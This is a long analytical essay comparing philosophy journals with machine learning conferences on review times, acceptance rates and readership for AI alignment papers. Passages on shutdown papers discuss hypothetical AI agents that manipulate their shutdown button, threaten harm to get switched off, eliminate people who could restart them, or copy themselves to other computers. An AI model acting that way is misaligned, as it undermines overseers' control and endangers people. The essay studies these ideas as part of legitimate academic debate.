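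The journal's policy on using AI is almost the opposite of the NeurIPS position track's. Authors and referees may use LLMs freely if they take responsibility for the result. The editors may also give referees an AI-generated report, but probably only after the referees have submitted their own, so that it does not steer them all towards the same points. Riedel expects the editors to reject poor submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI wrote them. That may work while authors need an invitation, but a small board could not read as many submissions as the NeurIPS position track, which received nearly a thousand in 2026.

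In September 2026 the Alignment Journal was still inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. In its first announcement, it promised to publish figures on its speed, referees' workload and authors' satisfaction. These figures will not show whether its referees catch bad arguments. To find that out, the journal could send some papers to two separate sets of referees, as NeurIPS did. It considers about $3,000 a paper reasonable to spend on referees, so a second set for 20 papers would cost around $60,000.

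## Acceptance rates and time to publication

Machine learning conferences announce how many papers they accepted and set their decision dates in advance. Most philosophy journals don't publish enough data for outsiders to check what authors say about them, so estimates of how long philosophers wait have to combine a few journals' own statistics with reports from volunteers. The Alignment Journal has promised to publish figures on its speed.

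### One acceptance from 403 submissions

The *Journal of Philosophy* is one of the most selective philosophy journals. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) drew attention to the journal's statistics for papers submitted between January and 1 July 2025.

| Outcome by 1 July 2025 | Papers | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 192 | 17 |
| Rejection with comments | 63 | 77 |
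| Revise and resubmit | 9 | 90 |
| Acceptance | 1 | 61 |
| Withdrawn, or failed an initial check | 30 | not given |
| Still in progress | 108 | not given |

The day after publishing these numbers, Daily Nous added a correction saying that the single acceptance leaves out papers submitted in 2024 and accepted in early 2025. A paper that needs a round of revision will rarely finish review within six months of submission, so the number mostly measures how often the *Philosophical Review* accepts a paper without asking for changes. Brian Weatherson was surprised that it had done so even once, since it had not for several years when he last looked.

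The share of papers that the *Journal of Philosophy* eventually accepts is higher, but still very low. Weatherson noted that the journal seemed to have accepted about 90 percent of revised papers the year before, so he expected it to accept about nine of the 403, or 2.2 percent. Some of the 108 unfinished papers could add to this. The journal publishes about thirty papers a year and would receive about 800 at the 2025 pace, so it cannot accept more than about 4 percent for long. For papers from March to May 2024, it reported four acceptances out of 238, or just under 2 percent. It does not seem to have published figures for 2026.

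The average waits in the table are also misleading. A paper that arrived on 1 June could count towards them only if the editors decided on it within a month, so the slowest decisions are missing. The 2024 figures are less affected, because only 2.9 percent of the papers were still undecided. The averages that year were 47 days for a rejection without comments, 127 for one with comments and 142 for an invitation to revise. The journal may have become faster since then, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to that.

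The best way to avoid both problems is to calculate the acceptance rate after a journal has decided on nearly all the papers submitted in one year. In the discussion at Daily Nous, David Wallace pointed to such figures for the journal *Ethics*. Of 510 papers submitted in 2022, all but one had a final outcome by April 2024, and the journal had accepted ten, or 2 percent.

### Other philosophy journals

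PJIP (2024), a project that collects data on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1 percent across 50 journals in 2023. This average gives a small specialist journal as much weight as *Ergo*, which received 897 submissions, so it does not show a typical submission's chance of acceptance. On average, desk rejections took 14.2 days, external review took 94.7 days, and publication took another 91 days after acceptance. The three time averages come from different sets of 20 to 27 journals, because few journals could supply all the data.

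BJPS accepted 10 percent of its 607 submissions in 2024. The journal took an average of 13 days to desk-reject a paper, 71 to reject one with referees' reports, and 78 to ask for major revisions.

A journal can reject most papers and still decide quickly, so selectivity alone doesn't explain the long waits at other journals. *Political Philosophy*, which the former editors of the *Journal of Political Philosophy* founded, accepted 7 percent of its 374 submissions in 2024. The journal made 92 percent of its decisions within two months and 99 percent within three, according to Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)*. Other journals may find this pace hard to match, since *Political Philosophy* was new and its editors already knew the field well.

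### What authors report

The American Philosophical Association (APA) survey is the main source for journals that publish little about themselves. The philosopher Andy Cullison created it in 2009, and authors had filed over 9,400 reports by April 2024. The APA (2024) warns that nobody knows how accurate these reports are, and that many people believe they overstate acceptance rates.

The American Philosophical Association's survey has pages on *Philosophical Studies*, which published the special issue on AI safety, and on the *Journal of Philosophy*, the *European Journal of Philosophy* and the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*.

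| Journal | First verdicts reported | Average wait for a verdict | Average time to publication | Reported acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophical Studies* | 743 | 4.2 months | 8.5 months | 20.5% |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | 181 | 7.7 months | 10.2 months | 21.5% |
| *European Journal of Philosophy* | 228 | 3.3 months | 6 months | 18.0% |
| *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* | 449 | 2.9 months | 10.6 months | 13.6% |

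The acceptance rates include papers accepted after revision as well as those accepted at once. The rate for the *Journal of Philosophy* is at least five times what the journal has room to publish, so people whose papers were accepted must be far more likely than others to fill in the survey.

The figures on revision are more informative. Authors reported that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* immediately accepted only one paper in 449 first verdicts, but accepted 60 of the 80 papers they revised. At *Philosophical Studies*, 81 percent of revised papers succeeded. These rates are probably too high as well, but a paper invited for revision clearly has a much better chance of acceptance than the journal's overall rate suggests.

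Self-selection may distort the reported waits too, since someone who has waited eighteen months has more reason to complain than someone who got a desk rejection in a week. *Philosophical Studies* gives a median of 24 days from submission to first decision, while the survey average is more than five times as long. A few very long waits explain part of the gap, because they raise an average but hardly affect a median. They can't explain all of it, because the median of the 50 latest survey reports, filed between August 2024 and May 2026, is three months. Only 13 of those 50 authors heard within 24 days, compared with half of all authors by the journal's own figure.

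Referees rarely report within 24 days of a paper's arrival, so many of *Philosophical Studies*' fast decisions must be desk rejections, and its median is a poor guide to how long refereed papers take. The survey is a better guide, but the waits in its 50 reports vary too widely, from three days to 18.6 months, to show what to expect. One graduate student waited nine months for an invitation to revise, and the paper took 17 months in all. The journal also seems slow compared with others. In PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)*, it had the longest average review, 3.67 months, of the twelve journals with the most reports. *Ergo* had the shortest, at 1.47 months.

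### Conference odds and dates

The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.52 percent. NeurIPS describes this rate as on par with previous years, although submissions had more than doubled since 2020. Some authors suspected that the conference had rejected good papers for lack of space. The chairs replied that the number of accepted papers was comfortably below the venue's capacity and that space had played a negligible role.

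If so, the gap in acceptance rates between NeurIPS and the *Journal of Philosophy* is not mainly evidence of different standards. A conference that receives twice as many good papers can accept twice as many, up to the capacity of its venue, while a journal that prints 56 or 60 pages a month has to reject more of them. Wallace blames philosophy's low rates partly on its prestigious journals being mostly general ones, which receive papers from every part of the discipline.

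NeurIPS does not seem to have published its main-track acceptance rate for 2026. The latest figure from a comparable conference is from ICLR, which reports accepting 27.4 percent of its 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, or 5,355 papers. But those submissions include 5,042 that authors withdrew, often presumably because of poor reviews, and others that the conference desk-rejected. ICLR accepted 38.9 percent of the 13,763 papers that got a decision at the end of review. The 27.4 percent rate is more useful to an author deciding whether to submit, and the 38.9 percent rate to an author who has seen her reviews and is deciding whether to withdraw. Neither rate applies to position papers, of which NeurIPS accepted about 8 percent in 2025.

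The main advantage of a conference is that authors know when they will get a decision. Full papers for NeurIPS 2026 were due on 6 May, and NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists 24 September, 141 days later, as the date for author notifications. This is longer than the average external review at a philosophy journal, but it includes the author response, and no author has to wait 18 months. The meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, seven months after the submission deadline.

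The 141 days don't include the time an author waits for the submission deadline. Someone who finishes a paper in June has to wait eleven months for the next NeurIPS deadline or send it to another conference. Authors can avoid this wait by submitting to a machine learning journal, which has no such deadline. NeurIPS will include some journal papers in its 2026 meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

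### If the author keeps trying

An author whose paper fails will usually send it somewhere else, so the time to a verdict understates the time to acceptance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The author can then expect (1 − p)/p rejections before the first acceptance. With p = 1/4, for example, three attempts fail for every one that succeeds, so she can expect three rejections. This gives

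expected time = time for the successful round + ((1 − p)/p) × time for a rejection

A review round at NeurIPS takes 141 days, whether the paper is accepted or rejected. At the 2025 acceptance rate, an author can expect an average of 3.08 rejections before an acceptance, so the expected total is 141 + 3.08 × 141, or about 575 days.

The calculation for BJPS needs more assumptions. A successful paper might take 201 days: 78 days until a request for major revisions, the full twelve weeks for revision, and another 39 days until acceptance. If two thirds of rejections come from the editors after 13 days and one third come with referee reports after 71 days, the average rejection takes 32 days.

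| Inputs | Chance of acceptance | Expected rejections | Months per rejection | Months for the successful round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2025 rate and 2026 dates | 24.5% | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 19 months |
| BJPS 2024, two thirds of rejections at the desk | 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 16 months |
| BJPS 2024, every rejection after review | 10% | 9 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 28 months |
| *Philosophical Studies*, APA survey | 20.5% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 25 months |

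A philosopher who submits a paper to journals like BJPS can expect three times as many rejections as a NeurIPS author, but may finish slightly sooner because most of those rejections take two weeks. A NeurIPS author who follows the rules waits months, even if the paper never had a chance. A quick desk rejection takes up far less of an author's time than a slow rejection with a poor report, though philosophers often resent desk rejections because they come without comments.

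The last row is the least reliable. The survey overstates the chance of acceptance, which makes the expected total too short, but it may also overstate the waits, which would make the total too long. Five of the 50 latest reports on *Philosophical Studies* ended in acceptance, and using that rate (p = 0.1) instead of 0.205 raises the expected total to nearly four years.

No author can follow the procedure that the formula describes. The *Journal of Philosophy* does not let authors resubmit a rejected paper unless the editors invite them to, so they have to try another journal, where the odds differ. At the *Journal of Philosophy*'s 2024 acceptance rate of 1.6 percent, an author who could keep submitting there would expect about 61 rejections, which would take almost eight years even if each came without comments after 47 days. Authors avoid this by submitting to less selective journals, where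 their chances are better. NeurIPS is held once a year, so a conference author who submitted only there would need three years, instead of fourteen months, to go through three rejections.

The chance of acceptance also varies from paper to paper. At 141 days a round, a paper with an even chance each time needs about nine months on average, and a paper with a 10 percent chance needs nearly four years. The average for all papers describes neither. An author doesn't know which kind she has written, but rejections give her some evidence. If she starts by thinking both equally likely, then after three rejections the probability that hers is the stronger kind is

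0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.15

Her chance at the next attempt has fallen from 30 percent to about 16. The formula assumes that it is still the same.

The attempts depend on one another in other ways. An author can use the reports to repair the paper, which should improve its chances. On a narrow topic such as shutdown, however, the next editor may invite a referee who has already recommended rejection, and a premise that most specialists reject will draw objections at every journal. Someone else may publish the same argument in the meantime. Many authors give up, so the average time for published papers is probably shorter than these totals.

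### The dates of one paper

The timeline of D'Alessandro's paper on deontology is unusually well documented. He posted an excerpt in May 2023, and submissions to the *Philosophical Studies* special issue closed on 1 November. The journal accepted the paper on 25 May 2024 and put it online on 13 June. The printed version appeared in a 2025 volume.

If D'Alessandro submitted on the last day, acceptance took 206 days, about two months longer than a NeurIPS decision takes. The paper appeared online 19 days later. Counting from the excerpt would give a delay of thirteen months, and going by the volume's year would misdate the argument to 2025. Only the 206 days measure the review process, and they include any time he spent on revisions.

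This is one accepted paper in a guest-edited issue with a deadline, so it was probably faster than most. Still, conference papers on similar questions have taken as long or longer from first posting to publication. Turner and colleagues' paper on power-seeking and Ngo and colleagues' paper on alignment each took roughly two years. The dates don't show whether earlier rejections or the authors' own rewriting caused these delays. Either way, comparing a paper's whole history at a journal with a conference's 141 days would be misleading.

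### Which arguments go out of date

Alyssa Timin, who manages the *Journal of Philosophy*, told a student in the Daily Nous discussion that the journal is not currently "ideally suited to fast-paced debates." This may rule out some arguments about AI safety, depending on what those arguments assume.

D'Alessandro's main claim is only that deontology doesn't guarantee safety, so no new model can refute it in the year between an excerpt and a journal article. A new model can't refute Thornley's theorems about shutdown either. But fewer people will have a reason to care about such arguments if developers stop trying to build the kind of agents the arguments describe, and referees who know only the philosophical literature may not notice the change.

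Some claims in Levinstein and Herrmann's paper on lie detection will become outdated sooner than others. A newer LLM might handle negated sentences better, and probes trained on it might then pass the test that earlier probes failed, so anyone reading the paper long after publication should check its experiments against newer ones before relying on them. The paper's conceptual objection, that such a probe could be tracking what most people accept, would still apply.

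Long reviews do the most harm to arguments about trends. Every new model adds a point to the graph that Ge, Bastani and Bastani dispute in their position paper, and after two years of review the extra points might clearly favour either exponential growth or an S-shaped curve. A proposal can become outdated even faster. Vishwarupe and colleagues' paper would lose most of its purpose if NeurIPS settled the question of reproducibility standards while a journal was still looking for referees. A fixed decision date therefore helps authors like these a great deal.

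An argument that includes dates can stay relevant through a long review. Carlsmith's argument begins with a claim about what will be possible by 2070, and two years of review would leave most of that period remaining. Delay can even improve an argument, since a premise about how developers will behave becomes easier to check as they build more systems.

Long review times can create extra work for philosophers who write about AI, regardless of how the technology changes, because each new referee can ask for replies to whatever has come out since the last submission. For example, a paper on instrumental convergence that spends two years in review may need a new section for every journal, even if its argument is sound, because Gallow, Tarsney, Thorstad and others have all published on the question recently.

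Preprints solve part of the problem of slow publication. D'Alessandro's excerpt let other researchers discuss his idea a year before the journal accepted the full paper. A preprint also establishes who had an idea first, which protects an author from losing credit to someone who publishes sooner.

Readers of a preprint get the argument before referees have tested it, and an excerpt may leave out the replies to objections. They may also rely on a step that the author later changes. Gallow's draft was called *Instrumental Convergence?*, and the journal article is *Instrumental Divergence*, so even a reader who remembers the draft's title could miss the version that passed review. Posting early also makes anonymous review harder. It is probably still worthwhile if the paper is about a proposal that developers are considering now, but a philosopher writing about what any rational agent would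 do loses less by waiting.

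## Who reads the published papers

A preprint can reach people who never read the journal that later publishes it. A paper on shutdown or power-seeking may interest academic philosophers, machine learning researchers, people who work on AI safety, and policy makers. These groups overlap, but they find papers in different places and read them for different reasons.

### How each audience finds a paper

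Academic philosophers can subscribe to journals' email alerts or search PhilArchive, and they often answer one another in print. In 2024, Inchul Yum argued in *Philosophy and Technology* that if language agents, which use an LLM to plan and act, are easy to align, malicious people could more easily build harmful ones. Kirk-Giannini replied in the same volume.

Sometimes few philosophers download a paper. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. PhilArchive added the paper in June 2024 and has since counted 68 downloads, 22 of them in the six months before the count. Other people will have read the open-access journal version or the draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted on a forum.

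Machine learning researchers rely more on conferences and arXiv. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* for *Philosophical Studies* but also posted it on arXiv under artificial intelligence, where technical researchers would see it. Talks can also reach technical researchers, though fewer of them, as Neth's workshop talk on the Off-Switch Game did.

Safety researchers use arXiv too, but much of their discussion happens on forums. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that the latest safety research often circulates as preprints and as blog posts on sites such as LessWrong. Philosophers also advertise their papers on forums. Helena Ward and Jen Semler wrote *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* with a co-author, who announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum with the abstract and a note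 that it was open access. According to the announcement, *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper for its special issue on superintelligent robots.

Policy makers probably encounter most of these arguments second-hand, through advisers, newspapers or short briefs. In July 2026, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) in Munich published a brief on value alignment that cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Its readers learn in one sentence that developers usually assume a system that follows people's preferences will also respect their values, but that sentence does not include the arguments against this assumption. A citation in a brief also does not show that any official read it.

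### What citation counts can show

Citations are the easiest evidence of readership to find, but citation counts for the papers on power-seeking and shutdown are hard to compare. *The Off-Switch Game* has been public since 2016, and Neth's criticism of it only since 2025. Machine learning researchers also write far more papers than philosophers do, so there are many more papers that might cite a machine learning paper.

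The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. In an invented example, a philosophy paper has 12 citations where the average is 3, and an older machine learning paper has 150 where the average is 60. The philosophy paper scores 4 and the machine learning paper 2.5, so the correction reverses their ranking.

The result also depends on the paper's field. If the philosophy paper is about AI and is cited mostly by AI researchers, one could compare it with AI papers instead. If those average 20 citations, its score would fall from 4 to 0.6. Title changes cause another problem because a database may split Gallow's citations between *Instrumental Convergence?* and *Instrumental Divergence*.

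A citation count also doesn't show who cites a paper or why. The table gives examples of later works that discuss or use the main papers on power-seeking and shutdown.

| Paper | Later work | Field of the later work |
|---|---|---|
| *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) | Two technical analyses (2017 and 2024) | Machine learning |
| *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) | Neth (2025) | Philosophy |
| *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) | Gallow (2024) | Philosophy |
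| *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) | Tarsney (2025) | Philosophy |
| *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) | Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) | Philosophy |
| *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* | *ShutdownMod* (2026) | Machine learning |

In these examples, philosophers engage with machine learning papers, but machine learning researchers engage only with other technical work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are an exception, since they have technical training and rely on Thornley's philosophical work. A few hand-picked cases cannot establish that this pattern is typical.

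### A philosophy paper for machine learning researchers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which treats people's preferences as the basic facts about what they value. They split this approach into four theses and propose an alternative to each.

| Preferentist thesis | Main objections | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People choose roughly as if they were maximising a utility function | They make systematic errors and cannot always rank their values on one scale | Models of people with limited time and attention, and more than one scale of value |
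| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require this, and the theory is silent on which preferences are acceptable | Systems whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task |
| An AI system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences | Her preferences change over time and between contexts | The standards of a good assistant, or of whatever role the system has |
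| An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences | The total may not track welfare or what people could accept | Norms that the people affected agree on, with different norms for different systems |

The first thesis matters in practice because developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. To learn from such choices, researchers often assume that the probability of a choice c rises with its expected utility:

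P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably a person picks what is better for her. If two options are worth 1 and 0, someone with β = 0 chooses at random, someone with β = 1 picks the better option 73 percent of the time, and someone with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time.

This model treats every mistake as random noise, but people make the same mistakes repeatedly. Someone who overestimates small probabilities will keep buying lottery tickets, and a system that learns from her purchases may overestimate how much she values the tickets. Researchers could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences. However, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so if β may be negative, choices alone cannot show whether a person usually picks what she wants or what she does not want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann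 that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd ones.

A second problem is that preferences leave out reasons. Two people may both prefer the same reply from a chatbot, one because it is kind and the other because it is short. A utility function can give that reply the same number for both people, but they will disagree about the next reply if it is short and cruel. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to learn evaluative concepts such as kindness, as well as people's choices.

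Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should help negotiate these standards. A critic might reply that people's opinions about the standards are just more preferences. They can answer that judging what a standard requires differs from preferring something all things considered. A manager may want an assistant to help her deceive a rival and still judge that a good assistant would refuse. It is less clear what developers should do when people cannot agree on the standards, which is likely for the most contested questions.

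In early September 2024, days after the preprint appeared, Jeremy Gillen publicly objected to the second thesis's reliance on Thornley's idea that an agent can lack a preference between continuing to run and shutting down. Gillen imagined an agent that will get good news with probability 0.9 or bad news with probability 0.1, and then decide whether to shut itself down. The agent prefers continuing to run after good news to continuing after bad news, but has no preference between either of these and shutting down.

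If the agent shuts down half the time whatever it learns, the probability that it gets good news and keeps running is 0.45, and the probability that it gets bad news and keeps running is 0.05. It can do better by always shutting down after bad news and shutting down only 44.4 percent of the time after good news, which keeps the overall probability of shutdown at 0.5. Gillen concluded that such an agent would have a reason to manipulate its shutdown button. Zhi-Xuan replied that Thornley had already acknowledged cases like this as a limitation. Gillen found the other arguments he checked in the paper strong.

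### Why they chose a philosophy journal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California, Berkeley, University College London and Cambridge. Zhi-Xuan was a doctoral student whose research included probabilistic programming. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Zhi-Xuan said the paper was largely an attempt to translate old philosophical discussions for a more technical audience. A machine learning conference might seem a more natural place for such a paper.

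The form of the paper probably explains part of the choice of venue. The preprint has 26 pages excluding references, almost three times the NeurIPS limit, and the 51-page journal version is the longest article in the July 2025 issue. The paper reviews a debate and sets out a research agenda instead of reporting experiments. ICML had a position track in 2024, but an author would have had to cut the paper to perhaps one of its four theses. Work on the paper had also begun almost two years before the preprint. The special issue, which had a machine learning researcher as guest editor, was an unusually good fit.

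The paper is unusual for philosophy too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that it is deliberately broad and argues briefly, without aiming to settle any one thesis. D'Alessandro's referees asked him to answer objections to individual steps, which would be hard to do for four theses at once. The journal still accepted Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper on 9 October 2024, so its referees or editors evidently valued the overview.

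Technical readers could read the paper without going to the journal, because Zhi-Xuan posted a preprint on 30 August, about six weeks before the journal accepted the paper, and a revised version on 6 November. Gillen could therefore criticise the paper while the journal was still reviewing it.

### Who has used it, including a laboratory

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) seem to have made the most substantial use so far of the critique of preferentism. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which Google lists among its research publications, they build on it to ask what influential alignment papers mean by "values". They annotated 94 papers and found that most do not define the term and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also draw on anthropology and sociology, so the critique has reached people who study AI from outside both philosophy and machine learning.

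Ahmed and colleagues took part of the framework for a new study from the philosophy paper, which is a much stronger sign of influence than a passing citation. But a research paper on a company's website does not describe how the company trains its models. Showing influence on training would require a document, such as a training policy or a safety report, that cites the argument as a reason for a decision.

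Some laboratory researchers also write philosophy papers. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind is first author of a paper on alignment as the fair treatment of competing claims, published in the July 2025 issue. Colleagues may hear about these researchers' arguments in meetings and never cite the papers, so citations can understate philosophers' influence inside a company as well as overstate it.

### Two maps of separate communities

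Judging by the main studies of the field, no one has published a study of who reads what across philosophy journals and machine learning conferences. Two studies examine a related division, between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which mostly concerns present harms such as discrimination.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, collected up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the proceedings since 2018 of the two largest AI ethics conferences. No peer-reviewed conference covers only safety, so they took 383 safety papers from an earlier review and gathered 1,397 more from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers.

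The two researchers used only titles and abstracts. Software converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. One researcher also sorted the papers by hand, in random order, giving each up to three categories of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

Ethics papers are mostly about discrimination and fairness, while safety papers are more often about badly specified systems, robustness and monitoring. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. But both groups worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Both also study how to learn human values and preferences, a problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper addresses.

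The two sets of abstracts have also become more alike over time, mainly because the safety abstracts have become more like the ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's style more similar, so part of the convergence may be in style rather than subject matter.

Researchers who write about similar subjects may not read each other's papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalised coexistence", in which groups attend the same events but talk past each other, and one group may rediscover what another already knows without citing it. They did not examine citations, so their data cannot show how common this is. Their method also creates some of the division, because they took ethics papers from only two conferences, and a fairness paper at ICML would not count as ethics. They acknowledge that their ethics papers leave out philosophy of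 AI published elsewhere, though their sources for safety papers include the Center for AI Safety and the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers have worked.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences down to 6,442 on safety or ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stay within either the safety or the ethics community. If authors chose partners at random from the pure safety and pure ethics groups, the figure would be about 51 percent.

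The 83.1 percent figure seems to describe how rarely specialists in one field work with specialists in the other, and to ignore half of the authors. Roytburg and Miller classify 51 percent of the authors as mixed because their papers contain keywords from both fields. The percentages they give for each community, 73.5 for safety and 68.2 for ethics, produce exactly 83.1 overall only if collaborations with mixed authors are left out. However, a single keyword can make a paper mixed, so many mixed authors may have only a slight interest in the second field.

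Co-authorship is also a poor guide to what researchers read. Gallow has no machine learning co-author on his paper about power-seeking, but he clearly read Turner and colleagues closely. Neither study covers philosophy journals, so the gap between philosophers and machine learning researchers could be wider or narrower than the one these studies describe.

### How forum readers received the fellows' drafts

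The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellows posted drafts in 2023 that offer a rare chance to see safety researchers reading philosophy. The draft on shutdown-seeking AI, included in *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, drew a good deal of comment.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing, and that an agent which achieves it has no further reason to gather resources. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep checking and making more, whereas an agent that has shut down cannot do anything.

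To make the agent useful, its developers would put obstacles between it and shutdown. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the agent access in return for completing tasks. If it secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, which would alert the developers to the dangerous ability.

Several readers objected that a shutdown-seeking agent could achieve its goal by behaving badly. If an AI system whose goal is to get staples threatens to blow up a building, it risks being switched off, which would stop it from getting any. A shutdown-seeking system that made the same threat would achieve its goal by being switched off. Goldstein and Robinson had already considered manipulation and argued that, if it worked, the only result would be a shutdown. This does not answer the objection, because the system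 might do great harm first to show that its threat was serious.

Other readers asked whether a system that wanted permanent shutdown would try to eliminate anyone who could turn it on again. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, asked what "itself" would mean for a program that runs many copies of an LLM and can train new ones. Goldstein suggested that a language agent could count as shut down once it stopped adding to its memory. Gwern answered that it could still act on its existing memories, for example by copying itself to other computers. A machine learning referee might ask such questions about implementation, which here exposed a gap in the definition of shutdown.

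The sharpest dispute was about originality. Gwern wrote that others had already proposed the idea, as the draft's own citations showed, and that this version added nothing particularly new or good. Goldstein replied that Soares and colleagues had only briefly considered agents that seek shutdown before turning to agents that are indifferent to it, and asked for other examples. Gwern declined to look for any, saying the idea was not useful.

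Another philosopher at the Center for AI Safety thought this was a bad way to judge originality. When he suspected a paper he was refereeing was derivative, he said, he looked for a specific published work with the same theory and dropped the criticism if he could not find one. If experts in a field know of no such work, a paper on the idea is useful because it gives them something to cite. Private conversations do not count, since the rest of the field cannot consult them.

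A forum regular defended Gwern. He said that people had discussed shutdown-seeking for about a decade, mostly in comment threads that used many different terms and were now hard to find. He also pointed out that Gwern had given detailed reasons for rejecting the proposal.

Both sides were partly right. The draft cites Soares and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues that links shutdown-seeking to negative rewards, so the basic idea was not new. But the critics named no earlier source that combined a single shutdown goal, obstacles and a tripwire. A referee who rejected the paper because of half-remembered comments would give its authors no source to check. The philosopher's rule prevents this, though it can also give academics credit for ideas that forum users had already discussed and abandoned.

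*Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 30 December 2023, two months after the special issue's deadline. One reader had suggested that the abstract hint at how the tripwires work, because many people would otherwise not read on, but Goldstein and Robinson kept it almost word for word. At least one later proposal for training agents to accept shutdown cites their paper and Martin and colleagues' as exceptions to the view that shutdown-seeking agents would be of little use.

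Forum criticism was more productive in a discussion of related work on language agents. Goldstein and a co-author had argued that these agents are easier to understand because they store their goals in English. A reader objected that an agent could store the opposite of each task and reverse it before acting, so its English notes would not mean what they appear to mean. The co-author conceded that one has to know how an agent works before interpreting its notes, and clarified that they had claimed only that this knowledge makes a translation possible. A journal referee could have raised the same counterexample and prompted the same clarification, but outsiders would probably never have seen either.

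### From citations to changed research

The Center for AI Safety wanted its fellows to produce "new conceptual frameworks to guide technical research", and the fellows received $50,000 for a workshop that brought technical and conceptual researchers together. A philosophy paper meets the Center's goal if it leads someone to design a different experiment or system, and citations from other philosophers do not show whether it has.

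Changes in practice are hard to trace to one paper. Zhi-Xuan said in the interview that constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, is closer to the contractualist approach than training on bare preferences is. But Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022, two years before the paper, so the paper's influence cannot explain the resemblance. Ahmed and colleagues found that most of the 94 papers they studied rely on preferences, but any that appeared before August 2024 could not have responded to the critique.

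The clearest links between philosophical argument and technical work come from people who do both. Thornley helped train agents in small grids to test his own proposal about shutdown. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan also released a technical paper on agents that learn social norms by watching others. If an agent repeatedly sees others pass up resources they could have taken, it infers that a rule forbids taking them and starts to follow the rule. According to The Cognitive Revolution, groups of these agents could maintain such norms across generations and avoid problems like overfishing.
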